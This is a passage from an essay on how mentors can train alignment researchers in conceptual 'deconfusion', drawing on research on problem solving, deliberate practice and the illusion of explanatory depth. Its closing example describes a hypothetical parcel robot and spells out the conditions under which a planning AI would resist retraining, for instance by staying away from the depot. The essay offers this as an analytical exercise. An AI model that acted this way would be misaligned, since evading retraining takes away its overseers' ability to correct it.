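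However, students can get better at recognizing which method a problem needs. In a 1982 study, Schoenfeld and Herrmann asked students to sort mathematical problems by similarity before and after an intensive month-long course on problem solving. Before the course, the students sorted the problems by the objects or words in them. Afterward, they sorted them more as experts did, by the principle needed to solve them. Wentworth hopes framing exercises will produce this kind of improvement, although someone can recognize the right method and still fail to carry it out.

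### What are you doing, and why?

Learning more strategies wouldn't have helped the student who kept calculating. Schoenfeld collected more than a hundred videotapes of high school and college students working on unfamiliar problems. He drew timelines of how solvers divided their time between reading, analysing, exploring, planning, carrying out a plan and checking. In about 60% of the attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and never reconsidered it. One pair kept to their approach for the full twenty minutes and, when asked afterwards, couldn't say how it would have helped them solve the problem.

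For comparison, Schoenfeld recorded a mathematician working on a difficult problem. The mathematician had fewer of the relevant facts and procedures at hand than most of the students did. He spent more than half his time trying to make sense of the problem, and he regularly commented on his progress. He had many bad ideas but dropped them quickly. He solved the problem, and most of the students didn't.

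This is one person, although Schoenfeld considers him fairly typical of experts. Thomas DeFranco later found that not all mathematicians work so well. He gave four problems to eight mathematicians with national or international reputations and to eight others who also had doctorates and publications. According to Selden and Selden, the eminent group solved the problems in 29 of 32 attempts and the other group in 7. People in both groups sometimes forgot a useful fact, such as the law of cosines, but this held back only the less eminent group. DeFranco concluded that universities teach mathematics without teaching problem solving. That may be true, but he chose one group for its success, so the difference could also reflect talent.

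Schoenfeld tried to teach students to monitor themselves. In his college course, they spent about a third of class time working in groups of three or four. He walked around the room and could ask any group three questions at any moment: What exactly are you doing? Why are you doing it? How does it help you? At first the students generally didn't know how to answer. Once they realized that he would keep asking, they began to discuss the answers before he arrived. He says this took most of a semester to become a habit.

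He also describes two students who, after the course, began a problem with an unfounded assumption, noticed it within a few minutes and tried another approach. After eight and a half minutes of complicated calculations, they decided they were getting nowhere, started again and soon found a solution. Fewer than 20% of attempts after the course followed the old pattern of choosing an approach and sticking to it regardless, and students solved more problems. Schoenfeld gives these figures without a comparison group, and he was evaluating his own teaching. But the students' behaviour changed in the way he had trained, which is better evidence than higher scores alone.

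Ordinary teachers may find this harder. Schoenfeld also describes a project in which Frank Lester and two colleagues taught self-monitoring to two classes of twelve-year-olds for about 16 hours over 12 weeks. They concluded that students need regular practice with many kinds of problem over a long period. They also concluded that teachers find it hard to keep monitoring and modelling good habits when students are struggling with the basic material.

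The three questions apply to deconfusion almost unchanged. Take the researcher who wanted an honest AI and ended up training a program to report where the cheese is in a maze. This researcher can easily answer the first question by describing the program exactly. "How does it help you?" is harder to answer, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't reveal what the AI is trying to do.

### Whether there are general strategies to teach

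Some psychologists think this line of teaching is a mistake. In *Teaching general problem solving does not lead to mathematical skills or knowledge*, Sweller, Clark and Kirschner (2010) accept that students can learn to use Pólya's strategies, but argue that no body of randomized, controlled experiments shows that learning them makes people better at solving problems.

Sweller and colleagues base their explanation of expertise on chess research. When researchers showed players a position from a real game for five seconds, masters could reproduce about 70% of it and weekend players about 30%. When the pieces were placed at random, both groups managed about 30%. The masters did better on real positions because they had learned to recognize tens of thousands of them and the best moves in each, not because they had better memories in general. Sweller and colleagues think that mathematical skill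 works the same way, and that people already use the one general strategy they need, looking for steps that reduce the distance to the goal. They conclude that teachers should spend their time on mathematics and give novices plenty of worked examples, which are problems with every step of the solution written out.

Worked examples do seem to help. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 55 studies, Christina Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples improved mathematics performance by about half a standard deviation on average. But these studies mostly concern methods the teacher already knows how to demonstrate. Treffers (2019) objects in *Direct instruction and problem solving* that Sweller's theory sets explanation against independent problem solving and neglects forms of teaching in between, where the teacher gives help as students need it. Schoenfeld's course is one of these intermediate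 forms. Schoenfeld grants that recognition explains much of what looks like strategy, but notes that chess players at the limit of their ability still have to think about what to do.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schoenfeld splits "try special cases" into techniques for particular kinds of problem, so he teaches something close to the specific strategies that Sweller and colleagues recommend. In his 1979 experiment, both groups studied worked examples, and the group that improved had the strategies labelled in its examples. Seven students are too few to settle the question, but the result favours explaining the strategy along with the solution. The sides still disagree about monitoring, which applies to any problem and doesn't consist of remembered solutions. DeFranco's less eminent mathematicians knew a great deal of mathematics but solved few of the problems.

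For deconfusion, the objection supports Wyeth's view that mentees should first learn decision theory and learning theory properly. It is also a reason to give them worked examples of deconfusion, including the failed definitions and the reasons for abandoning them. Published papers rarely include such details, but Gillen's account of his model of an agent comes close to a worked example.

### Finding the problem

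Schoenfeld's students were given a problem, an advantage that a deconfusion researcher lacks. Schoenfeld acknowledges this limitation in his research, where he chose the problems and goals and people worked on them for a short time. Outside the laboratory, both the problem and the goal often change along the way. He also prepares his classes carefully and, according to Selden and Selden, knows which approaches students tend to suggest and where each one leads. A mentor can prepare like this for an exercise on thermostats, but not for a confusion that nobody has resolved.

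Research on problem posing, in which students write their own mathematical questions, comes closer. In *The Art of Problem Posing* (1983), Stephen Brown and Marion Walter recommend a method called "what if not", in which you list the features of something familiar and ask what happens if you change each one. Pythagoras's theorem says that *a*² + *b*² = *c*² for a right-angled triangle. Changing the angle leads to the law of cosines, and asking about whole-number solutions with a higher power leads to Fermat's Last Theorem. A mentee could do the same with expected utility theory by asking what happens if the agent can't work out every consequence, or if it can rewrite its own preferences, both of which researchers study.

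People who are good at solving problems also tend to be good at posing them. Edward Silver and Jinfa Cai gave 509 middle school students a short story about three people sharing a long drive and asked them to write questions about it. The better problem solvers wrote more questions, and more complex ones. The study doesn't show that practice at one improves the other. The students also already had clear concepts like distance, so they had to find questions without having to work out what the words meant.

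### Repairing the definition of a polyhedron

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote about what happens when the words are also unclear. His *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) is an imaginary classroom discussion, based on the history of mathematics, about Euler's formula for polyhedra: corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher offers a proof. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat. Removing the face reduces the total by one, so the flat network should give 1. Draw lines to divide it into triangles, then take the triangles away one at a time. If you do this in a suitable order, the total stays the same until one triangle remains, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

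A pupil then suggests a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another pupil protests that this isn't a real polyhedron and proposes a definition that excludes it. Lakatos calls this "monster-barring". It saves the formula, but the only reason for the new definition is that the old one allowed a counterexample. A more cautious response is to claim the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. That is safe but needlessly excludes other shapes that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

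Lakatos prefers to find the step in the proof that fails. If you remove a face from the outside of the hollow cube, you can't stretch the rest flat, because the inner surface is a separate piece. The formula should therefore cover only polyhedra that you can stretch flat after removing a face. This condition admits the L-shaped block and excludes the hollow cube because the proof fails for it. It also excludes a picture frame, for which V − E + F = 0. Other counterexamples reveal problems with other steps, and the pupils' idea of a polyhedron improves as they repair the proof.

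Lakatos invented these pupils and made them remarkably quick, so the book isn't evidence that real students can learn to do this. It does describe a mistake that a mentor can look for, monster-barring, as when a mentee adds "and isn't a rigid object" to a definition of "optimizer" to exclude the bottle cap.

The mentee usually has no proof to inspect, but a mentor can ask for a claim the definition is supposed to support and an argument for it. Suppose the mentee uses Flint's definition and claims that every optimizing system is hard to stop, because it returns to its course when disturbed. The marble in the bowl meets the definition, but a wall stops it. The mentee could insist that marbles don't count, but it would be better to notice that the argument assumes the system recovers from any disturbance, while the definition requires recovery only from some. The mentee then has to say which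 disturbances matter when people are trying to switch off an AI.

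## Whether conceptual work meets the conditions for deliberate practice

Psychologists who study expertise think practice works best when people learn promptly how each attempt went. Lakatos's pupils learn that a definition has failed as soon as someone thinks of a counterexample such as a hollow cube, but a mentee who revises a definition of "agent" may work for months without finding out whether the new version is better. This delay could be a serious obstacle to training.

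K. Anders Ericsson, who studied violinists and pianists, gave the best-known account of deliberate practice. His paper *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* (2020) restates the conditions he and two colleagues set out in 1993. The learner must have a clear goal, understand the task and be able to do it alone. They must also get immediate feedback they can act on and be able to repeat the same task or a similar one. A teacher must diagnose the learner's errors and choose tasks that address them. For example, a violin teacher notices that a student plays fast passages unevenly and assigns an exercise. The student plays it alone all week, listening for uneven notes, and the teacher checks the result at the next lesson.

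Ericsson calls practice "purposeful" if it meets every condition for deliberate practice except having a teacher, as when a chess player studies positions alone. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) distinguishes purposeful and deliberate practice from naive practice, which is just doing the activity, as when friends play tennis. Someone who writes about agency for years may be getting only naive practice.

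### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined 88 studies that compared how much people had practiced with how well they performed. The average correlation was 0.35. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that practice accounts for, which is about 12%. Practice mattered most in games, where it accounted for 26% of the differences, followed by music (21%) and sports (18%). It accounted for only 4% in education and under 1% in professions. (Corrected figures, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) give in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, are 24%, 23%, 20%, 5% and 1%, and 14% overall.)

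Practice also explained more of the differences in performance when the activity was more predictable. It accounted for 24% of them in activities like running, 12% in ones like fencing, and 4% in ones like handling an aircraft emergency. It isn't obvious where deconfusion belongs on this scale. Unlike an emergency, the problem doesn't change while you think about it, but there is almost no limit to what you could try next.

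Ericsson objected that the 2014 analysis counted activities such as attending lectures and watching sport on television, which give no individual feedback. When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the differences, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. The correction depends heavily on how reliably people remember their past practice. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6, and dividing 29% by 0.6 already gives 48%. Dividing by 0.8, the figure Hambrick and colleagues had used for chess and music, would give 36%.

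Hambrick and colleagues also point out that Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had previously cited in support of his own view. They quote papers in which he allowed learners to design their own deliberate practice, and others in which he required a teacher. Ericsson denies that he changed the definition. Their complaint about his wording seems fair to me, but lectures and television are still poor examples of what he had in mind.

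A mentor can mostly ignore this dispute. If every mentee improved by the same amount after the same hundred hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them but would still be worth doing. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can enormously improve a person's performance. They cite a college student who went from repeating about 7 random digits from memory to repeating 79 after more than 200 hours of training, although that student could always find out exactly which digits were wrong.

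### When to trust an intuition

Much of what a mentee needs to learn is intuitive judgement, such as a sense of which conflicts between intuitions are worth pursuing. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions fail, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions succeed. They compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they largely agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes skilled only if the environment has reliable cues and the person has had enough opportunity to learn them. An experienced firefighter may sense that a building is about to collapse because there are usually warning signs. A stock trader has much less to go on, since a stock's current price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price.

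A study of nurses in neonatal intensive care should encourage mentors who can't explain their own taste. Some of the nurses could tell that an infant had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. They then made a course for new nurses. Someone could interview experienced alignment researchers in the same way about ideas they had dropped or pursued. But blood tests eventually showed which nurses were right, and nobody has such a test for a definition of agency.

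According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if the information is poor. A tidy definition will therefore tend to feel right whether or not it is, so a researcher's confidence in it is not a reliable test.

They also find that an expert is often skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A conceptual researcher could likewise be very good at finding holes in a definition but have no special ability to tell which concepts will matter for AI safety. Mentees have more reason to trust the researcher's advice about holes in a definition, since other people can check whether the holes are there.

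Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because his hands were spreading the disease. In a kind learning environment, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and the situations you learn from match the ones you will face later. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, or the situations you learn from differ systematically from the ones you will face.

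In another of their examples, a manager hires people who do well on a test, gives them excellent mentors, and takes their later success as evidence that the test works. A researcher who gives the most attention to the mentees who seem most promising could make the same mistake.

### Where deconfusion falls short

Deconfusion doesn't easily meet Ericsson's requirement of a clear goal. Ericsson and Harwell explain that trained musicians can imagine a sound they can't yet produce, so they can hear how their attempt differs from it. A mentee can't do this with a clarified idea, because imagining it clearly would mean already having it. Smaller goals avoid this problem. For example, a mentee trying to find a system that Flint's definition classifies wrongly knows when to stop, unlike one trying to become less confused about agency.

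Mentees can do many of these smaller tasks alone, and a mentor can often choose one that targets a mentee's weakness. Someone who thinks only of typical examples can practice finding borderline ones. But Kwa struggled to come up with a pair of conflicting intuitions, and nobody had an exercise for that.

Conceptual work falls furthest short on immediate feedback. Kwa's team abandoned one direction after another and, in his view, learned very little from it. John Wentworth's exercises in *MATS Models* also lose their feedback as they become more like research. Participants who estimated how long a program would take to run could check by running it, but when they had to design an experiment to get a revealing view of a system, the exercise depended heavily on Wentworth's feedback to each group.

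Still, conceptual work does offer some feedback. Someone may find a counterexample within minutes, and people can sometimes recognize an answer they couldn't have found. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with a puzzle in which people try to say what "dive", "light" and "rocket" have in common. Few find the answer quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" when they hear it. Carrick Flynn likewise found disentanglement research easy to recognize once someone had done it well. But a false clarification may also produce this feeling of recognition.

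Feedback also doesn't help a learner who can't perceive it. Ericsson and Harwell describe recordings of children aged seven to nine practicing music alone. The wrong notes were audible, but the children didn't recognize them, and they played the piece through a few times with hardly any improvement. A mentee who doesn't notice that "goal" has changed meaning halfway through an argument is in much the same position.

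Repetition is difficult because you can't practice on a confusion you've already resolved. Once you understand why 8 + ∞ = ∞ isn't strange, you need similar confusions to practice on, and real research provides them slowly. Chess masters learn to recognize tens of thousands of positions, while a researcher who spends a year on each confusion will resolve a few dozen in a career at best.

Finally, a teacher has to know how people acquire the skill. Violin teachers can draw on centuries of experience, whereas MIRI introduced the term "deconfusion" in 2018. Having an experienced teacher isn't enough, either. Ericsson remarks that motivated students of an experienced tarot reader can do all their assigned practice and are still very unlikely to get better at predicting their clients' futures. Alignment mentors can at least show a mentee that an argument is invalid. But a mentee's hard work and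 a mentor's confidence aren't evidence that the mentee is learning, because tarot students can also work hard for a confident teacher.

For now, deconfusion as a whole doesn't meet the conditions for deliberate practice, though some of its parts meet those for purposeful practice. The proposed substitutes all supply a missing condition, usually feedback, by changing the task. Their value as training depends on how much of deconfusion remains in the new task.

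### Physics puzzles with known answers

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum and posts there as Raemon, thinks people can get better at thinking about problems with poor feedback by first practicing on problems with good feedback. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he describes training himself on *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that require little formal physics. A typical puzzle asks whether the hole in an iron ring gets larger or smaller when you heat the ring. It gets larger, although it may seem that the metal should expand into the hole. If you cut the ring and straightened it into a bar, heating would lengthen the bar, including the edge that used to surround the hole, so the hole would be larger when you bent the bar back into a ring.

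Arnold tries to reach 95% confidence before looking up the answer. He then asks how he could have solved the puzzle better, and grades himself mainly on whether he learned something new about how to think. Over time, he checks whether he is getting better at the puzzles, and then at his job. He wants people to keep redesigning the exercises to bring them closer to the work that matters while keeping success easy to judge.

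The book's answers are immediate and reliable, but learning which of three options is correct doesn't tell you which step of your reasoning went wrong. A commenter on the post recommends writing out your reasoning when you make a forecast, so that you can check all of it when the result arrives. This would help with the puzzles too.

In *Rationality Research Report* (2024), Arnold says it took 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at the puzzles, and that this kind of practice is exhausting. He had also run a one-day workshop during a MATS programme, followed by individual sessions with three participants, and was becoming more interested in teaching people to make better plans. He worries that someone who designs both the training and the test will end up teaching to the test, so he would like other people to write test questions from fields he knows nothing about.

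These puzzles train a skill related to deconfusion rather than deconfusion itself, because someone else has chosen the question and everyone knows what "larger" means. In *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club*, Arnold treats them as a testing ground for some of the subskills of research. One important subskill is recognising that you can be confused without feeling confused, which a person learns by being 95% sure that the hole shrinks and then finding out that it doesn't.

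Another commenter objects to putting feedback first. Feedback loops work well in engineering, where you know what you want to build and can measure how far away you are, but in an early science you don't yet know what you are aiming at. The commenter thinks the approach could do harm in alignment. This objection is stronger against choosing research by how quickly it gives feedback than against choosing exercises that way. A researcher who works only on questions with quick answers will probably avoid the confusing ones, like the imaginary researcher who ended up locating cheese in a maze. Someone who spends two weeks on physics puzzles can return to the confusing questions afterwards.

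Arnold has also proposed a good way to test such training. A large group would work through hard problems from several very different fields, each in a random order. If people who meet a problem late in the programme do better on it than people who meet it early, practice on the other problems has probably helped. He would also include a control group that doesn't take the programme. The same design would work for deconfusion if someone could score the answers.

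### Confusions that history has settled

A mentor could make an exercise closer to real deconfusion by giving the student a confusion that people once had and later resolved, and hiding the resolution. For example, mixing a kilogram of water at 0°C with a kilogram at 80°C gives two kilograms at about 40°C. If you use ice at 0°C instead of the cold water, the ice melts and you get two kilograms of water at about 0°C. This is baffling if "heat" means both what a thermometer measures and what the hot water gives up. In the eighteenth century, the chemist Joseph Black separated the two and recognized that melting ice absorbs a large quantity of heat without getting warmer.

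The mentor would give the mentee only the measurements, ban words like "energy", and ask for concepts that make the results unsurprising. The mentee's concepts may differ from Black's, so the mentor should test them on a new case rather than mark them by how closely they match. For example, they should help explain why a pot of boiling water stays at about 100°C however long it sits on the stove.

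This exercise trains much of the target skill, since the mentee has to notice that one word covers two things and then separate them. The main practical problem is that most mentees learned the answer at school. Cantor's treatment of infinity has the same problem for anyone who has studied mathematics. The mentor would have to look for resolved confusions in subjects the mentee has never studied, such as the history of accounting for an engineer. The mentor also does part of the work by choosing two measurements that expose the confusion, whereas the original researchers had to discover which measurements mattered.

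Using only successes as exercises also risks survivorship bias. Hogarth and colleagues describe this as learning only from the cases that survived, such as estimating the chance of business success by looking at existing businesses. If all the exercises come from confusions that somebody resolved, mentees will learn that persistence works, but not how to recognize a question they should drop. A mentor could also include questions of that kind. For example, chemists once believed that burning metals released a substance called phlogiston, and some tried to explain why the metals got heavier by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. A mentee given their observations should question whether phlogiston exists before trying to explain its weight.

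### Predictions and existing evidence

Mentees can also practice on their own research by predicting how it will go. Participants in Arnold's proposed programme would record whether they expected their current approach to succeed or reach a dead end. His series of posts, also called *Feedbackloop-First Rationality*, extends this to predicting how one's plans will turn out, especially when the prediction could change the plan. People are well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

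Calibration alone doesn't show much skill. Suppose two mentees forecast whether each of ten research directions will work, and only one direction does. The first mentee gives every direction a 10% chance, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which to pursue. The second gives a 50% chance to two directions, including the one that works, and no chance to the rest. This mentee is also calibrated and knows much more. The average squared error, a standard way to score forecasts, is 0.09 for the first mentee and 0.05 for the second, so a mentor should look at this score as well.

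A mentee who predicts a dead end will usually give up and never learn whether the prediction was right. The mentor could occasionally ask them to spend another week on a direction they wanted to drop, although this takes research time. It also helps to predict something that doesn't depend on the mentee's own opinion. For example, "by Friday I will have an example small enough to work through on paper" is a better prediction than "I will understand agency better by Friday." This practice trains people to decide when to give up on an idea, which researchers need to be able to do, but it doesn't give them better ideas.

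In Wentworth's "Existing Evidence" exercise, you take a claim and ask what you would expect to see in everyday life if it were true. He argues that we usually have a great deal of relevant evidence before running any experiment. Suppose a mentee claims that anything that keeps a quantity steady must contain a model of whatever disturbs it. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without representing the weather, so the claim is false as stated. It might still be true of systems that act before the disturbance arrives, like a householder who reads the forecast and lights a fire. The mentee can now distinguish reacting from anticipating, which the original claim had blurred together.

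In this exercise the mentee practises deconfusion itself and gets an answer in minutes. But the exercise needs a claim that could be false. A definition of "agent" can't be tested until someone says what follows from being an agent. People may also look only for cases that support their claim, so it would be sensible to have a partner look for counterexamples.

### AI models as critics

A mentee can also ask an AI model for feedback. In *Rationality Research Report*, Arnold suggested employing people as "thinking assistants" who would listen to researchers and keep track of their goals. This was partly meant to help develop AI tools for the same purpose, since he thought the language models of early 2024 weren't yet reliable enough. Models have improved greatly since then. A mentee can now get a detailed critique of a definition almost at once, as often as they like, but the critique also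 has to be accurate.

Accuracy is much easier to ensure in mathematics. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a formal proof, and one of Arnold's commenters thinks teachers should use them because the feedback is so much better. But suppose the party host had proved a theorem about the first formula, which allowed five invitations for seven o'clock and five for eight. Lean would accept any valid proof, because it only checks whether the theorem follows from the definitions. Someone else would have to decide whether the definitions describe a successful party.

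AI models are trained under a similar limitation. Developers can reward a model for a correct calculation or a program that passes its tests, but they have no answer key for definitions of agency. A model's judgement of those definitions therefore depends more on what it learned from human writing and on how people or other models rated its replies. If the raters liked confident, well-organized criticism, the model may have learned to write that whether or not the criticism is correct. In Hogarth's terms, the setting in which the model learned may not match the one in which the mentee uses it. This is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that models judge conceptual arguments badly, since skill at finding errors in proofs could carry over.

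Mentees can avoid much of this problem by asking the model for things they can check themselves. If it suggests a bottle with a spring-loaded lid as a counterexample to a definition of "optimizer", the mentee can apply the definition to the bottle and see whether it gives the wrong answer, regardless of how the model found the example. If the mentee asks whether the definition is now good, they have to trust the model's opinion. Mentees should also look for counterexamples themselves before asking, or they will only practice checking them.

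A mentor who wants to rely on a model's opinions could test it first. Suppose the mentor writes 20 arguments with a deliberate mistake and 20 without, and the model objects to 18 of the flawed arguments and 15 of the sound ones. An objection is then only 1.2 times as likely for a flawed argument as for a sound one, so it should hardly change the mentee's mind. The arguments need to be new, because the model may have been trained on the published discussions of thermostats and bottle caps. Even a good result would show only that the model can find the kinds of mistake the mentor knows how to make on purpose.

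## Mistaking familiar vocabulary for understanding

People often feel they understand things they can't explain, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Newcomers to alignment can learn to use terms like "optimization pressure" fluently within weeks, so they may mistake familiarity with a topic's vocabulary for understanding. A mentee who makes this mistake is unlikely to ask for criticism of the idea, because it already seems clear.

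### Zippers and bicycles

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002 and demonstrated it in experiments described in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, saying how each step causes the next, and rated those four again. Their ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation according to a later calculation from two of the original studies.

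Ratings fell much less for facts, such as capital cities, and for the plots of films. They didn't fall at all for procedures like cooking pasta, so people weren't overconfident about everything. Someone who tries to name the capital of Brazil finds out at once whether they can. People also cook pasta often and see how it turns out, but they hardly ever have to explain a zipper. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete. "The slider pushes the teeth together" sounds complete, but it leaves out why the teeth stay together.

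Some of the drop may occur because people answer a different question the second time. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know what to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. Similarly, people who rate their understanding of a zipper may be thinking about what it does. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) told some of their 83 students to rate how well they understood the physical workings of each device. These students' ratings fell by 0.6 standard deviations, less than the other students' ratings did, and for a hand-operated air pump the illusion disappeared.

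*The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested what people actually knew about bicycles by asking them to add the rest of the frame, the pedals and the chain to an unfinished sketch. Of 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, 44% drew a bicycle that wouldn't work properly. Most often they put the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. 40% also picked a wrong picture when they could choose from four, so poor drawing wasn't the main problem. Lawson told a second group to think about what each part does, but 60% still made a drawing error, compared with 9% of cycling enthusiasts.

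Trying to explain something exposes a gap in your understanding only if you can tell that your explanation has failed. The non-experts' ratings of their own knowledge fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points after the test. Some told Lawson they were surprised by how little they knew, but others presumably never noticed that their bicycle couldn't steer.

### Experts, search engines and AI models

Psychologists have found the illusion many times since. For example, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants.

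In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people also overestimate how well they understand political policies. After trying to explain how a policy would work, people rated their understanding lower and expressed more moderate opinions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate this in three preregistered studies with about a thousand people. Ratings of understanding fell again, but opinions didn't become more moderate. A mentee could likewise admit that they can't explain why an AI would resist shutdown, yet remain just as sure that it would.

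Education doesn't reliably protect people from this illusion. Gaviria and Corredor describe a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, but not for everyday topics. Fisher and Keil think the graduates hadn't noticed how much detail they had forgotten. Lawson's cyclists did well, but many of them cycled every week, while a graduate may not have used the laws of thermodynamics since the exam. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that working scientists may have the illusion too, in which case a mentor could be as wrong as a mentee.

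People can also mistake having access to an explanation for knowing it. In experiments published in 2015, Fisher and colleagues had some people search the internet for explanations of things like zippers. These people then rated their ability to explain unrelated things higher than people who hadn't searched did. *You Understand, So I Understand* describes a similar effect, in which people feel they understand a phenomenon better after hearing that somebody else understands it, even though nobody has explained it to them.

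*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to AI will make illusions of understanding worse. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is mostly about how well people feel they understand. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at diagrams of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with or without an explanation written by a language model. They felt they understood the decisions better with the explanation, and they may well have been right. The effect was moderate (0.47 standard deviations of the difference between the two conditions). *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that did test understanding. After reading explanations of an AI system's behaviour, people felt they understood it but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

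A mentee who asks a language model to explain "optimization pressure" will get a few clear paragraphs in seconds, and they may be accurate. The mentee could test their own understanding by closing the window and working through a case the explanation didn't cover.

### Guessing the teacher's password

Teachers can unintentionally reward this mistake. Yudkowsky's *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007) describes a class in which students feel a metal plate beside a radiator and find that the far side is warmer. Saying "I don't know" earns no credit, and the teacher has used the phrase "heat conduction" several times that term, so one student suggests, "Maybe because of heat conduction?"

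But conduction should make the near side warmer. If the student had used the idea to work out what to expect, they would have noticed that they felt the opposite. They might then have wondered whether someone had moved the plate. In the version Yudkowsky tells elsewhere, the teacher had turned it around before class. The student was guessing which words the teacher wanted to hear, which Yudkowsky calls guessing the password.

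He had done the same at nine, when he was proud of knowing that light is made of waves. Years later, he spent three days thinking about the wave equation until it seemed obvious, and realized that he had never known what physicists meant by "wave".

A commenter defends the student by arguing that people learn language by copying others, so saying "light is made of waves" may be the first step in learning what a wave is, before the details. This seems right, and mentees would soon stop speaking up if their mentor mocked every half-understood term. But the phrase becomes a problem when the teacher accepts it and nobody returns to the details.

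### Why alignment terms may be especially easy to misuse

Nobody seems to have tested alignment trainees for the illusion, so what follows is an inference from research on other people and subjects.

"Optimization pressure" usually means something like how strongly a process selects for a certain result. The term doesn't specify what the process chooses between or how. Engineers might generate a thousand answers and keep the one with the highest score, or they might adjust a network's weights a little at a time. In either case, a mentee can say that a model found a loophole "because of optimization pressure." If the model hadn't found one, the mentee could have said there wasn't enough pressure, so the term doesn't explain either result.

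Optimization pressure has no parts to look at, as a bicycle does, so a mentee mostly has to rely on other people's reactions to find out whether they understand it. A mentor who hears the term used in a suitable place will probably nod, assuming that the mentee means the usual thing by it.

People also overestimate how well they know what words mean. *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* reports four experiments on this and suggests that people don't realize how much they rely on others to settle exactly what a word refers to. You can talk about ferrets and weasels without knowing the difference, because a zoologist knows it. With "agent" or "optimizer", each person may be relying on someone else to know the precise meaning when nobody does.

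Familiarity may make this worse, because people tend to take ease of thinking as a sign of understanding. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* describes a study in which students reported understanding a paragraph about climate science better when it came with a photo of a flooded street, which contained no information about the science. A term that a mentee hears every day could have a similar effect.

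There is less evidence that people overrate their understanding because they think they ought to have it. Gaviria and Corredor earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people considered more desirable to understand, but they didn't find this effect in their 2024 experiment with 255 students. Blaming the illusion on a mentee's wish to impress would therefore be premature.

Alignment researchers may also be less prone to the illusion than most people, since they learn to distrust their own vocabulary from methods like Taboo. A mentee who uses a term fluently may understand it well, but a mentor can't tell from fluency alone and has to ask.

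### A robot that delivers parcels

Suppose a mentee says, "Training puts optimization pressure on a model to become goal-directed, so a sufficiently capable model will have a coherent goal and resist attempts to change it." Many people in the field would let this pass. The mentor instead asks for an example of a system simple enough to describe completely. The mentee chooses a robot trained to deliver parcels around a small town, with a reward for each parcel that arrives.

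The mentor asks what the training is choosing between. The mentee thinks of two programs the robot could end up with. One has memorized which way to turn at every junction for each address. The other has a map and uses it to find the shortest route. If the roads never change, both programs deliver every parcel and earn the same reward, so there is no pressure towards the one that plans. If different roads close each day, the memorized turns often lead to a barrier and the planner earns more. The pressure therefore depends on the changing roads, which the original statement didn't mention.

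Next, the mentor asks how the planner would resist if the engineers intended to retrain it tonight to collect rubbish. The planner's map shows streets but no engineers, so it can't compare a future in which they retrain it with one in which they don't. The mentee fixes this by letting the planner predict what the engineers will do. But if its goal is to deliver today's parcels, it still has no reason to interfere, because the retraining happens after it has finished. Its goal would have to include delivering tomorrow's parcels, and it would need some way to prevent the retraining, such as staying away from the depot.

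The mentee can now offer a better statement: "If tasks vary too much for memorized responses to work, training is more likely to produce a system that plans. A planner has a reason to resist retraining if its goal covers what happens afterwards, if it can predict that retraining would interfere with that goal, and if it has some way to prevent the retraining."

This version is longer and claims less. It may still be wrong, since a network might cope with closed roads by learning many rules of thumb, without comparing routes. But someone can now dispute each part separately. The mentee has also discovered an assumption they had never defended, that the goal would extend past tonight. Someone could study whether training that rewards each day's deliveries can produce such a goal.

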